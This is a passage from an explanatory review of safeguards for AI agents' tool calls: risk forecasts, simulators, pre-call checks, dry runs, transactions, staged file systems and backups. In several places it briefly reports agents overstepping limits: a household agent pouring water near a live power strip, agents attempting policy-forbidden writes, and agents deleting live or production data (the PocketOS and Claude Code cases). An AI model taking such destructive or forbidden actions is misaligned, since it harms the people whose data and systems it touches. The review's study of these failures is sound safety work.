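The check also made agents use more tokens (the units of text that models process). In the digital workflows, they used an average of about 850,000 per task, 6.3 times as many as without predictions. In the household, they used 3.2 times as many.

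The forecasts themselves were unreliable, especially about later steps. Zhao and colleagues gave seven models the beginning of a recorded task and asked whether an action up to six steps ahead would be risky. The relevant measure is recall, the share of risky actions that a model flags. If 10 of 100 actions are risky and a model calls all 100 safe, its accuracy is 90% and its recall is zero. Several models' recall fell sharply after the first step, while their accuracy hardly changed. Forecasting several steps ahead is harder partly because the model must guess what the agent will do next as well as what will result. For a single write like purge_drafts, the relevant forecast is the one for the first step.

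A forecast can shift for no good reason. In the household simulation, an agent proposed pouring water into a mug next to a live power strip. The check blocked the action and returned advice to switch off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulation did not allow it. When the agent proposed pouring again with the strip still on, the predictor put the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, and the agent poured.

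### Scrambled predictions

Zhao and colleagues also altered the predictions in the required check to see whether their content mattered. They removed the explanation, damaged its key words, or replaced it with irrelevant text or filler. With irrelevant text, Qwen3.5-27B's safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, while its completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9. They take such results as evidence that agents do not properly use a prediction's content.

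That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. The four conditions changed only the explanation, not the verdict on whether the action was risky. The program could still block the same actions, so safety did not fall, as expected. The fall in completion suggests that Qwen had been using the explanations, since an agent that knows why an action was blocked can more easily find a permitted one.

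In a fifth condition, the researchers also reversed the verdict, so the check blocked actions it judged safe and allowed those it judged risky. Qwen's safety score rose to 90.1 and its completion score fell to 13.7. Gemini scored 100 for safety and 4.7 for completion. An agent that gets almost nothing done breaks few rules, so a safety score means little without the completion score.

The tests in which forecasts were optional give better evidence that agents use predictions badly. In the digital workflows, agents that asked for a forecast changed their next action about nine times in ten, but for each model, at most 20% of the counted cases went from unsafe to safe. Agents also used forecasts as reassurance. One agent prepared a compliance report, asked for a forecast, received a risk of zero and filed the report unchanged. The evaluation then recorded a violation of an access rule.

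All of these forecasts are about whether an action would break a stated rule. Nobody has run the same test on unexpected side effects of faulty tools, where the predictor would have even less information.

### Agents that seldom consult a simulator

In some of the tasks in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026), agents could try an action in an exact copy of the environment before taking it for real. These tasks included sliding boxes around a puzzle, crossing a frozen lake, finding a place in a building and moving objects with a robot arm. The simulator was never wrong, so bad forecasts could not explain any poor use agents made of them.

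Many agents rarely used the simulator to try out actions. GPT-5 did so in 21% of tasks, GPT-4o in 18% and the small model Qwen2.5-VL-7B in 7%. Llama 4 Maverick used it in nearly every task, but succeeded 27% of the time with the simulator and 35% without it. Most other models also did worse on average when they had access, and the two GPT-5 models gained only one or two percentage points. When the researchers required agents to simulate before acting, performance fell further.

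The agents' records contain some explanations. Some agents kept planning and replanning without making progress. Agents that simulated more often also failed more often, although hard tasks may have led to more simulation. In separate questions about images, agents tended to use the simulator to confirm an answer they had already chosen. Qian and colleagues recommend simulating several possibilities and comparing them. The third line of the purge_drafts list has a similar purpose, because it makes the agent say in advance what would count against its plan.

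These models date from 2025 or earlier, and games and robot arms differ greatly from databases. Still, the newer models in the study by Zhao and colleagues were no more likely to request an optional forecast in the household tasks, where they did so in 0% to 16% of cases. In the digital workflows, they requested one in 25% to 47% of cases.

### Testing the rules by experiment

Agents have made better use of predictions based on rules that had been tested on the system itself. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) returns to World of Workflows with a program that looks for the system's hidden rules. After a practice task, the program searches the record for changes that the tools' return values don't explain and guesses a rule that would explain them. It then tests the guess with further actions in a fresh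 copy of the system. Only rules that pass go into a list that the agent consults in later tasks.

In one case, the program first guessed that the system raises the cost of assets worth more than $10,000. It then tried some cheaper assets, and their cost changed too. The correct rule was that the system changes the cost whenever someone creates an asset. A further test showed that a later correction to the cost stays in place. If the program had tried only expensive assets, every result would have fit the wrong rule.

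Four models completed between 20% and 35% of the tasks without breaking a constraint when run as ordinary agents, and between 65% and 80% with the full system, which also tracks the current records and checks each action against company policy. The hidden rules accounted for much of the gain. When Gao and colleagues removed them from the version with GLM-5.3-Flash, safe completion fell from 75% to 40%. When they kept the guessed rules but skipped the tests, safe completion was 10 points lower than with tested rules.

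There were only 20 test tasks, so each was worth five points. They were also variations of the ten task types the program had practised on, so it had already encountered the rules that mattered. The result shows that an agent can benefit from knowing a system's hidden rules, but not that it could discover the relevant ones before an unfamiliar task.

Experiments may have an advantage even where the rules are readable. *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026) found that using a set of rules built once by experiment gave more accurate predictions than rereading the system's own rules for every question. This held for all three models tested, mainly because the experimental rules led to fewer predictions of changes that never happened. The result is consistent with the failure of the learned world models on CascadeBench, because those models had been trained on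 other companies' systems, while these rules came from the system being predicted.

Knowledge gained this way can go out of date. In the same study, agents revised a rule that had changed and added a new one, but none dropped a rule that the system no longer applied. The records can change too. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, describe an agent that sees a data snapshot marked as approved and plans to put it into use. If the snapshot then fails a validation test, the plan is no longer safe, even though the agent predicted correctly from what it saw.

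An agent can run a small experiment on purge_drafts without a copy of the content system. It could choose a date so early that only one or two drafts qualify, check that no published page uses their files, and copy the drafts and files before the call. If the files are gone afterward, the agent has learned that purge_drafts deletes files as well as drafts, which the documentation doesn't mention, and the other 210 or so drafts are still there.

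## Checking a call before it runs

Every call assumes that certain things are already true, for example that a file exists or a date is valid. A program can test many of these assumptions without running the call. Defensive programming means writing such tests into code. In *Robust Programming by Example*, Bishop and Elliott (2013) advise programmers to check all data that their code did not generate and to assume that callers have not read the documentation. When a check fails, the code should correct the problem or stop at once, so that the error does not spread. Design by contract makes the caller responsible for meeting a routine's preconditions, but a defensive routine checks them anyway.

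Bishop and Elliott describe a routine that creates or deletes a queue. Its first argument is a flag (1 to create, 0 to delete) and its second is the queue's size. A programmer who wants a queue with room for 85 items may swap them and pass 85 and 1. The routine treats any flag other than 0 as "create", so it makes a queue with room for one item and gives no error. Checking that the flag is 0 or 1 would have stopped the call. Bishop and Elliott prefer to split the routine in two, so that nobody can confuse the arguments.

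O'Reilly's *Error-Checking Strategies*, a guide for Python programmers, warns that checks made before an operation may repeat much of its work, and that a programmer can easily forget one. Python programmers therefore often try the operation and handle the error if it fails. This works well when a failure raises an error, but it doesn't catch silent failures.

### When a language model writes the calls

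In an ordinary program, a programmer writes each call once and it runs many times in the same form, so testing usually catches a misspelled name. An agent writes a new call each time, so nobody has tested it before it runs. *CAREFUL-BENCH* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) examined logs of 4,388 conversations with six models and found 464 calls to functions that did not exist.

A developer could describe each tool's effects and leave the checking to the model. Kovalenko and Redchych tried part of this by labelling 128 functions to show whether each one only reads, destroys something or is safe to repeat. The labels made no measurable difference to any of eight models, though the researchers did not tell the models to use them.

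Checks are more dependable in the harness because every call passes through it. An agent has an advantage over an ordinary program, since it can read why the harness rejected a call and write a better one.

*StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) studied 4,398 recorded runs of a coding agent and found that about 8% of its calls rested on a false assumption, usually about a file, a folder or a Python module. The paper also presents a program that works out what a proposed call needs and looks for it in the project. If the agent wants to run reproduce.py, for example, the program checks that the file exists and that the modules it imports are available. On 2,508 calls that experts had labelled, 94% of the program's warnings were correct, and it found 72% of the calls with false assumptions. It took a median of 1.5 milliseconds per call, while three language models doing the same job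 took more than 14 seconds and were less accurate.

In 79 tasks where the program had found such a call, blocking it and explaining why reduced the agent's token use by 11.8%. But the agent solved 48 tasks with or without the blocking. Most of these calls would have failed with an error message, so the check mainly saved the agent from having to recover from the error.

### Three checks on shell commands

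*Look Before You Leap* tests even simpler checks on shell commands, the lines of text that a person or agent enters in a terminal. Althoubi took 1,986 valid commands from a public collection of examples and altered them to make 7,944 invalid ones, for a total of 9,930 commands using 482 programs. The checker tests whether the command is grammatical, whether the program exists, and whether the program accepts the flags (options such as -r that change what it does).

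| Check | How it works | Example it stops | Invalid commands of this kind caught | Valid commands it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | The shell's own parser reads the command without running it | `grep "TODO notes.txt` (unclosed quotation mark) | 100% | 0 |
| Program exists | The system looks up the program's name | `grpe TODO notes.txt` | 100% | 0 |
| Flag exists | The checker compares each flag with a list taken from the program's help text and manual | `grep --deep TODO notes.txt` | 91.6% | 198 |

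Together, the checks caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. The false alarms all came from the flag check because only it relies on an incomplete source. The shell's parser defines what is grammatical, so it cannot be wrong about a complete command. But a program's help text may omit flags that the program accepts, or present them in a form the checker cannot read. For instance, the search program grep accepts both --color and --colour, so a list with only the American spelling would cause a false alarm on --colour.

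The 95.8% does not measure how many of an agent's own mistakes the checks would catch. Althoubi describes the tests that confirmed commands were invalid as independent of the checker, but both used the same parser and the same program lookup, so perfect scores on those two checks were guaranteed. Althoubi also ran the checker on 42 commands written by a Claude model, but all of them were valid, so there was nothing to catch.

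False alarms would also be a bigger problem in practice than in the benchmark, where four out of five commands are invalid. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of an agent's 1,000 commands are invalid. At the benchmark's rates, the checker would catch 19 of them but also raise alarms on 98 valid commands, so about five in six alarms would be false. Althoubi's proposed gate therefore blocks a command only if the syntax or program check fails, and gives a warning for a doubtful flag. In the benchmark, this gate would block half of the invalid commands and none of the valid ones.

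### Edits addressed by line number and by text

A badly formed shell command usually produces an error, but an edit to the wrong part of a file often does not. Suppose an agent wants to raise the standard shipping price in this file from 5 to 7:

```
1  currency: EUR
2  vat_rate: 19
3  shipping: 5
4  express_shipping: 5
```

Before the edit arrives, a colleague adds a comment at the top, and every other line moves down by one:

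```
1  # Prices for 2027
2  currency: EUR
3  vat_rate: 19
4  shipping: 5
5  express_shipping: 5
```

If the agent edits by line number, it asks the tool to replace line 3 with "shipping: 7". Line 3 now holds the tax rate, so the tool overwrites the tax rate and reports success. The file then has two standard shipping prices and no tax rate.

When the edit tool locates edits by their text, the agent asks it to replace "shipping: 5" with "shipping: 7". The tool finds this text twice, because it is also part of "express_shipping: 5", and returns an error without changing anything. The agent then quotes the tax line along with the shipping line. This longer text occurs only once, so the tool changes the right price even though its line has moved. If the colleague had already changed the price to 6, the tool would have found no match and returned an error, and the agent could have reread the file.

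Althoubi tested this with 640 edits to 224 Python files. The test first determined what each file should look like after the edit, then changed the original file, for example by adding a line or altering the indentation, and then applied the edit.

| How the edit finds its place | Correct in changed files | Wrong without an error |
|---|---|---|
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |
| Exact text | 17.6% | 0% |
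| Text, ignoring differences in spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
| Approximately matching text | 97.7% | 2.3% |

A line number doesn't specify what the line should contain, so the tool can't detect that the line has moved. After a shift of one line, edits addressed by line number silently corrupted 99.1% of the files. Quoted text lets the tool check the content before editing. Exact matching succeeded in only 17.6% of cases, probably because changed indentation is enough to prevent a match, but every failure was reported. Names are less reliable than quoted text. Even in unchanged files, edits addressed by function name changed the wrong function 12.7% of the time, because a file can contain several functions with the same name.

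Quoting text is safest if the tool also rejects ambiguous matches. When Althoubi let the tool use the first of several exact matches, 2.0% of edits silently went to the wrong place.

Anthropic's *Text editor tool* describes a replace command for Claude that requires the old text to match exactly one place in the file and should otherwise return an error message. The tool's insert command takes a line number, so it can still put text in the wrong place if the lines have shifted. In OpenAI's *Apply Patch* example, the model quotes the lines around a change, and the developer's software reports a failed edit to the model.

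### The price of refusing when unsure

Approximate matching is useful because files change, but it sometimes picks the wrong place. Althoubi's program Robust-Apply first looks for a single match that is exact or differs only in spacing. If there is none, it scores how similar other passages are to the quoted text, and accepts the best one only if

s₁ ≥ 0.90 and s₁ − s₂ ≥ 0.20,

where s₁ is the similarity of the best passage and s₂ that of the runner-up. If the two scores are 0.96 and 0.85, for instance, the program refuses the edit, because two such similar passages make it too easy to choose the wrong one.

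Robust-Apply made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but it correctly applied only about 51% of single edits to changed files, compared with 98% for ordinary approximate matching. In 1,000 such edits, ordinary matching would silently damage about 23 files. Robust-Apply would damage almost none, but it would refuse roughly 470 edits that ordinary matching gets right, or about 20 for each damaged file avoided. This trade is good if the agent only has to reread the file and try again, but Althoubi did not measure how often agents recover from a refusal.

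Althoubi describes the policy for both shell commands and edits as refusing when unsure, but the shell checker lets a command through if it can't find a list of the program's flags. Treating commands and edits differently is sensible, since most programs reject unknown flags themselves, whereas a file has no such check against an edit in the wrong place.

### Fixed rules for an airline agent

A call can be well-formed and still be wrong to make. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) studied this in *Reason Less, Verify More*, using 50 tasks in which an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer. The agent has a written policy that says, for example, which bookings customers may cancel, but the cancellation tool cancels any existing booking and reports success, even if the policy forbids it. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, 78% of the observed failures left the database in a wrong state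 without any tool returning an error.

The researchers turned four parts of the policy into fixed rules. Before each write, a short program checked the call against the database, blocked it if it broke a rule, and sent the agent the reason. The rules raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs, and a repetition with 750 runs per condition gave almost the same gain. If 78% of failures were also silent in the original 250 runs, the extra successes equal a little under a quarter of those silent failures.

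The rules differed greatly in quality. Reddy and colleagues counted a block as correct if the task's reference solution did not include the blocked call.

| Rule | Calls blocked | Correct blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel only bookings that the policy allows customers to cancel | 161 | 161 |
| Read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 |
| Follow the baggage allowance | 42 | 2 |
| Never change the number of passengers | 9 | 9 |

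Almost all of the improvement came from the cancellation rule. The baggage rule always returned the same verdict for the same call and database, but 40 of its 42 blocks were wrong, so someone still has to check that a fixed rule is right.

The cancellation rule was especially useful when a customer lied. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the rules handled this correctly in all 16 attempts because the cancellation rule checks the booking record, not the customer's claims. Agents without the rules succeeded at most once in 16 attempts.

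A stronger model, GPT-5.2, still attempted forbidden writes, and the rules raised its success rate from 61.2% to 71.6%. The researchers ran that test only once, so the true gain could plausibly be close to zero. They also did not try restating the rules more forcefully in the prompt, which might have prevented some of the failures.

After a call is blocked, the agent may not find a permitted way to finish. In one task, GPT-4o-mini kept getting the same refusal and failed all five attempts. In a set of retail tasks where the tools already rejected most forbidden calls, successes fell from 40 to 37 out of 64 with the rules in place, largely because a badly written rule blocked corrected calls that the tool would have accepted.

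The way a developer enforces a rule also affects how well it works. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) compares two ways to stop an agent from making changes before it has completed a verification step. Dividing the work into phases, each with its own permitted actions, did not reduce the share of premature writes (4.4%, compared with 4.3% for an unrestricted agent), and only 20.0% of tasks succeeded. With a single rule that refused any write before verification, none of the agent's 467 writes were premature, and 49.0% of tasks succeeded, about as many as for the unrestricted agent. The success rate is the more informative result because the rule prevents premature writes by design, while the success rate shows that agents could work with the rule in place.

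### What a passed check leaves open

These checks can establish that a call is well formed and that the known rules permit it, but not that the tool will do what its documentation describes. Althoubi explicitly assumes a faithful executor, meaning that whatever runs the call carries it out as written.

The call to purge_drafts would pass every check in this section. The tool exists, its argument is a valid date in the past, and the employee asked for the deletion. A rule against deleting files that published pages use would block the call only if the rule's author knew that the tool also deletes attachments and wrote the rule to check them. The call to the faulty grep_search would also pass, because the path is valid and the file exists.

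Checking the call's form would also have let the PocketOS deletion through. A rule against deleting production volumes would have blocked it, as long as the list of those volumes was correct.

Even a correct check can be out of date by the time the call runs. The Python documentation's *Glossary* describes a program that checks whether an entry exists, then fails to read it because another part of the program has since removed it. Programmers can prevent this by locking the data until the operation is over, but an agent often has no way to lock a company's database. The problem is less likely when an edit identifies its target by text, because the tool looks for that text just before changing it.

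## Dry runs, trial copies and undo

In a dry run, a tool reports what it would change without changing it. This can sometimes show what a call will do, which checking the call's form can't. But a programmer has to write the dry-run mode too, and it can be as wrong as the documentation.

### Previews on the command line

The program rsync makes one folder match another. With its delete option, it also removes files from the target that the source doesn't have, which is dangerous if someone swaps the two folders. With --dry-run, rsync compares the folders as usual and lists the files it would copy and delete. But it transfers no data, so it can't reveal that the target disk is too full.

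The command git clean deletes files that Git doesn't track, so Git can't restore them. With -n, it only lists what it would delete, in lines such as "Would remove notes.txt". When it would delete a whole folder, it prints just the folder's name, so one line can stand for thousands of files. Adding -x extends the deletion to files that Git is set to ignore, such as local settings and passwords, so a user who previews without -x and then deletes with it will lose files that weren't on the list.

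Many commands in PowerShell, Microsoft's command language, accept the option -WhatIf to preview their changes, but the command's author has to declare support for the option and add a test before each change. If the author forgets a test, that change can happen during the preview. Most commands without support reject -WhatIf with an error, but a simple user-written function may treat it as an extra argument, ignore it and make the changes. An agent should therefore check that a command supports the option before relying on it.

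### Terraform's plan

HashiCorp's Terraform sets up servers, networks and databases to match a configuration file. Its plan command lists what Terraform would create, change and destroy. According to Terraform's *resource instance change lifecycle*, a plugin called a provider describes what each resource should look like after the change and must mark anything it can't predict as unknown. If a new server needs the ID of a network that doesn't exist yet, the plan shows the ID as "(known after apply)".

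These unknown values can make the plan inaccurate. HashiCorp's *Inaccurate modifications in the Terraform plan* describes a plan that listed two changes, of which Terraform made only one. The other resource depended on data that Terraform could reread only during the real run. That data had not changed, so the resource needed no update.

In this case the plan overstated the changes, which wastes a reviewer's time but does no damage. It also marked the uncertain value "(known after apply)", so an agent at least knows what to check after the run. Most previews don't mark their gaps this way.

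### Client and server dry runs in Kubernetes

The design document *KEP-576* (2018) describes two kinds of dry run in Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines. With --dry-run=client, the command-line program only prints the object it would send. With --dry-run=server, it sends the request, which the server processes without saving the result.

A server dry run is more informative than a client one because the server fills in missing fields, tests the request against its rules and passes it to any checking programs the company has installed, which may alter it. Kubernetes' *APIServer dry-run and kubectl diff* (2019) gives the example of custom resource names, which only the server validates, so a client dry run can't catch a bad one. The same article introduces kubectl diff, a command that compares the result of a server dry run with the current object and shows only the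 differences.

Some values in a server dry run still differ from the real ones, including random IDs, creation times and network addresses. The Kubernetes server refuses a dry run if the request would trigger a checking program with side effects, but it relies on the program's author to declare whether the program has any. If that declaration is wrong, the dry run could make a real change.

The larger gap is that a dry run doesn't show what happens after the server saves an object. Other programs watch the saved objects and act on them, for example by starting a web service. According to Knative, an add-on for running web services on Kubernetes, a server dry run starts no services and contacts no external systems. When a user actually deletes an object, outside programs may start cleaning up at any time and in any order, and a dry run of the deletion shows none of this either.

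### How a preview of purge_drafts could mislead

Suppose the programmer of purge_drafts adds a dry-run option, and the agent uses it before the real call. The preview could still mislead the agent in three ways.

**The preview may run different code from the deletion.** The easiest way to write a preview is to count the drafts that match the date and return "212 drafts would be deleted". The real call runs another routine, which also deletes the attached files. The preview is correct about the drafts but omits the files, for the same reason that the documentation does. A client-side dry run in Kubernetes has this weakness because it never runs the server's code.

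**The state may change before the real call.** Suppose a better preview lists the 340 attached files, and the agent confirms that no published page uses them. Five minutes later, a colleague publishes a page with a picture from one of the old drafts. The agent makes the call, and the new page loses its picture. HashiCorp warns Terraform users of this problem and tells them to recheck the final plan before applying it. Terraform can also save a plan and later make only the changes listed in it, which HashiCorp recommends for automated use. If purge_drafts could save its list this way, it wouldn't delete drafts that qualified after the preview. But the picture would still be on the list, so the agent would have to check the published pages again just before the call.

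**A preview may leave out other systems.** The company might store its pictures with a separate image host. A preview could run the content system's real deletion code without contacting the host, and report only the changes in the content system. The agent would see 212 deleted drafts and no deleted files.

A programmer can prevent the first problem by having the preview and the deletion run the same code up to the last step, as the Kubernetes server does. An agent can't tell from the preview's output whether the programmer did this.

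### Making the change and taking it back

An agent can also run the real operation somewhere it can cancel or discard the result, or run an imitation of the tool.

| Method | What runs | What can still escape | What the agent may not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database transaction, then rollback | The real code on the real data | Emails, deleted files, requests to other services | Work that starts only after the commit |
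| Run on a copy | The real code on copied data | Anything the copy sends out, or reaches through a link or live password | Anything missing from the copy |
| Simulated tool | A program or model that imitates the tool | Nothing, if every write is simulated | Behaviour that the simulator's maker didn't know about |

A database transaction is a group of changes that the database either keeps together (a commit) or cancels together (a rollback). To preview a deletion, an agent can start a transaction, delete the records, look at what is left and roll back. This also shows changes that the database makes in response, such as deleting the comments that belong to a deleted page. While the transaction is open, it may block other users who need the same records. Some commands can't be rolled back. In MySQL, for example, dropping a table commits the transaction immediately.

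A rollback restores only what the database controls, so it can't recall an email or bring back a file deleted from disk. This would make it a dangerous way to preview purge_drafts. If the tool deletes the pictures directly from the disk, the agent will roll back, see all 212 drafts return and conclude that the trial was harmless, although the pictures are gone. Usually the agent can't try this, because a tool like purge_drafts opens its own database connection and commits before it returns.

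Running the call on a copy of the content system is a better test. The agent can compare the copy before and after the call, and open the published pages in it. It will find the missing pictures if the copy includes the picture files and the pages that use them.

The copy also has to be separate from the original. The Claude Code deletion reached live files through links in a test copy, and the agent at PocketOS thought it was working in a test environment. A copied content system may still have the password for the real image host, or a list of real subscribers to notify. Someone has to replace such passwords and redirect outgoing mail before the trial. If they disconnect the copy from other systems instead, the trial is safe but doesn't show what those systems would have done.

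### Staging changes to files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents YoloFS, which gives an agent a trial copy of the whole file system without copying every file in advance. When the agent changes a file, YoloFS stores the new version separately and leaves the original alone, but the agent sees the change as if it were real. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can return to any earlier snapshot. At the end, the user reviews the changes, and only the user can decide whether to apply them to the real files.

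To test this, the researchers wrote 11 small projects in which an ordinary command does hidden damage. In one, a linter (a program that looks for mistakes in code) deletes source files. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, noticed the damage and went back to the earlier snapshot in 8 of the 11. The researchers hadn't told it to look for destructive changes.

In the other three tasks, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. One script copied the source code to a staging folder and then deleted the original. The agent noted the deletion but treated it as a normal part of deployment. The user had not yet reviewed the changes and could still have rejected them.

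These results depend partly on the size of the projects, which had only 10 to 41 lines of code. The agent had a short list of changes to read, and most of the damage was easy to spot. YoloFS also completed 99% of 112 routine tasks, but each was a single operation the user had asked for, such as copying a file. These tasks don't show how often an agent would wrongly undo a legitimate command with many effects.

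With purge_drafts, a list of deleted files might not be enough. An agent that sees 340 deleted attachments next to 212 deleted drafts could easily think this was sensible tidying, as Claude did with the deployment script, unless it had first listed the files shared with published pages.

Staging also covers only files. A command can still send a request over the network, and if it reads a secret, nobody can undo that. YoloFS therefore asks the user before a command opens a protected file. Because it asks about files rather than commands, it required user input an average of 0.4 times per routine task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone.

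### Gecko: tools simulated from their documentation

Many tools run on another company's server, where an agent can't make a copy or open a transaction. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Gecko*, published in February 2026, imitate such tools with language models. Gecko needs only a tool's description and schema, and works as follows:

1. The agent proposes a call. A program checks the tool's name and the types of the arguments, and a helper model checks whether the values make sense. For example, it should reject "Apple Inc." where the tool expects the stock symbol AAPL.
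2. A helper model writes a plausible return and updates a short description of the current state, such as "apples in cart: 2".
3. When the agent has finished, a judge model compares that description with the user's request. If something is missing, the agent gets an explanation and starts again, up to three times.
4. The agent receives the successful plan as guidance and does the task with the real tools.

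The researchers tested Gecko on BFCLv3, a set of 3,633 tasks that require choosing and filling in tool calls, and on τ²-bench, where an agent serves simulated customers of a shop and an airline. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed without and with Gecko.

| Model | BFCLv3 | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.93 → 84.62 | 54.2 → 60.7 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 79.97 → 85.19 | 78.8 → 82.3 |
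| GPT-5.5 | 75.63 → 81.11 | 85.5 → 87.9 |

Most of Gecko's gain seems to come from its judge. On BFCLv3's longer tasks, Gecko raised GPT-4o's success rate from 61.0% to 72.0%, but the rate was only 61.5% when Zhang and colleagues replaced the judge with a rule that accepted any attempt containing a tool call. The simulated returns give the judge something to assess, but the agent benefits mainly from learning that its plan is incomplete.

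Depending on the helper model, the simulation caught only 63% to 71% of arguments that had the right type but the wrong meaning. The judge also accepted one in eight failed solutions. With its extra attempts, Gecko raised GPT-5-mini's success rate in the airline tasks from 57% to 65%, but nearly tripled the number of tokens per task.

The benchmarks measure the agent's mistakes, not faults in the tools. A simulator built from a tool's description can't reproduce a fault that the description doesn't mention. If Gecko imitated purge_drafts, it would probably return "212 drafts deleted" and record that the old drafts are gone. A helper model might predict that attachments disappear too, but it would base that prediction on the same description the agent has already read.

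Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that Gecko is less suitable for tools that depend on hidden or changing data, so in the τ²-bench tests they let the agent make real reads and simulated only the writes.

Simulated writes let an agent rehearse a long plan without sending emails or placing orders, but the agent needs the real code to find undocumented side effects.

### Whether agents preview without being told

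No published experiment appears to measure how often agents choose a dry run on their own. OpenAI tells its assistant to consider one before an irreversible step, but that instruction doesn't show how often the assistant does so.

The tests of YoloFS provide some indirect evidence, because Zhong and colleagues also gave the 11 tasks to four ordinary coding agents. In three tasks, the agent could have read the whole script before running it. Three others used make, a program whose -n option prints commands without running them. Claude Code discovered the danger beforehand in one of the 11 tasks, when it decompiled a program and asked the user whether to continue. Copilot discovered it in one other task, after reading the packaging scripts. Codex asked the user in all 11, but only because its sandbox had blocked the command, and its questions didn't mention the hidden effects. The researchers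 don't report whether any agent tried a preview option.

Kovalenko and Redchych measured a different precaution, asking the user for permission, with a scripted user who would answer. Of 712 conversations that required a destructive call, no model completed more than six in which it got the user's confirmation for every such call. This is weak evidence about dry runs, because the user had already requested the action and asking again may have seemed pointless. A dry run doesn't interrupt the user, so agents might use it more readily.

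Until someone measures this, a developer who wants a preview before every deletion should have the harness run the preview and give the agent the result. This works only for tools that offer a preview.

### Delayed deletion and compensating actions

If an agent can't learn the effects of a call in advance, it can prepare to reverse them. The safest design is to delay deletion. Many systems move records to a trash folder and erase them some days later. Railway now keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours. The delay gives people time to notice a mistake, but only if it covers everything the call removes. If purge_drafts moved the drafts to a trash folder but erased their files at once, restoring the drafts would bring back the text without the pictures.

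The delay also has to be long enough for users to notice the damage. Zhong and colleagues analysed public reports of agents damaging or leaking files. Among reports that showed when the user found out, 83% of users noticed immediately, 10% noticed later, and the rest were still unaware. For example, a picture missing from an old web page might go unnoticed until a visitor reports it several months later.

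When a tool has no undo, an agent may be able to reverse the effect with another call, known as a compensating action. This can cancel a booking or refund a payment, but it doesn't erase the original event. The customer may pay a cancellation fee, and someone may have acted on the booking before it was cancelled. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) therefore counts a repeated payment as a failure even if the agent refunds it.

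A compensating action also depends on knowing what the original call did. A developer who has read the documentation of purge_drafts would write an action that restores the drafts. To restore the pictures, the agent would have to know they were missing and have copies made before the call.

### Atomix: settling several calls together

A task often consists of several writes that make sense only together. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reserves a hotel, a flight and a car, then sends a confirmation email. If the flight booking fails, the agent should cancel the other reservations and not send the email. The paper's program, also called Atomix, runs between the agent and its tools and treats such a group of calls like a database transaction.

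For each tool, a developer writes a short adapter that lists the resources the tool uses and puts its effect into one of three classes:

- Atomix runs a reversible call at once, such as a hotel reservation, and compensates for it if the group fails.
- It holds back a bufferable change, such as an edit to a local file, and discards it if the group fails.
- It holds an irreversible call, such as an email, until the whole group is ready to commit. Meanwhile, the agent receives a message that the call is queued.

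Atomix also prevents agents from working with outdated information. It gives each transaction T a number e(T), and keeps a counter, called a frontier, for every resource. The frontier shows how far earlier work on that resource has finished. T may commit only if

frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r that T has read or changed.

Suppose transaction 7 cancels an order while transaction 8 changes its delivery address. Transaction 8 has to wait for 7 to finish. If 7 changed something that 8 had already read, Atomix aborts 8, and the agent tries again with the new information.

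In one test, GPT-4.1 attempted 30 shop tasks while researchers gave each call a 30% chance of failing. With Atomix, it completed 57% of the tasks without leaving duplicates or other leftovers. With six of the seven alternatives, it completed 0% to 7%. The seventh, which saves the agent's progress and replays it after a failure, reached 53%, so the test doesn't show that Atomix is better than replaying.

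The two methods differed more clearly when a failed task included an email. In 500 trials where the email should not have gone out, Atomix sent none, replaying sent 200, and compensation alone sent 400. Two other methods also sent none, but required more code for each tool. All the methods delivered the 500 emails that were supposed to go out.

This protection depends on the adapter. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately put the email tool in the wrong class, 300 of the 500 unwanted emails went out. Atomix also can't release two irreversible calls as a unit. If the first email goes out and the second fails, it can only stop and report what happened.

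Atomix can't control undocumented side effects. If the adapter's author classifies purge_drafts as reversible, the call runs at once, and the compensating action restores the drafts but not the pictures. If the author classifies it as irreversible, Atomix holds the call until the rest of the task has succeeded, and the call then deletes the pictures. The delay prevents an unnecessary deletion when another step fails, but it doesn't make the deletion any safer.

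### Backups that the same call can delete

A backup works even for side effects that nobody predicted, because it doesn't require knowing what the call will do. It does have to survive the call. Let p be the probability that a call destroys the original data, and q the probability that the backup is unavailable when that happens. The probability of losing the data for good is then

p × q.

Suppose 1% of calls destroy the original, and a separate backup fails in 2% of those cases. The data is then lost in 0.02% of calls, or one in 5,000. If the call that destroys the original also deletes every backup, the data is lost in 1% of calls, the same as with no backup, no matter how many copies there were.

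Railway's documentation described this arrangement at the time PocketOS lost its database, and full recovery was possible only because there was a copy at another site. Git has a similar weakness as a backup for coding agents. Zhong and colleagues point out that it stores a project's history in an ordinary folder inside the project, where the agent can delete or overwrite it. Git also doesn't save ignored files or anything outside the project.

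Among the incidents in the study with a known outcome, 23% ended in total loss and 17% in partial loss. People are probably more likely to report damage they couldn't repair, so the true shares may be lower.

A useful backup is one the agent doesn't have permission to change. Before calling purge_drafts, the agent could copy the drafts and their files to storage where it can add files but not delete or overwrite them. It should then open a few of the copies to check that they work, because GitLab's engineers didn't discover that their backups were missing until they needed one.

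Restoring a backup can cause further losses. If the company restores the whole content system to its state before the call, it recovers the pictures but loses everything colleagues have written since. With separate copies of the files, the agent can restore only the missing pictures.

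## Checking returns and effects after the call

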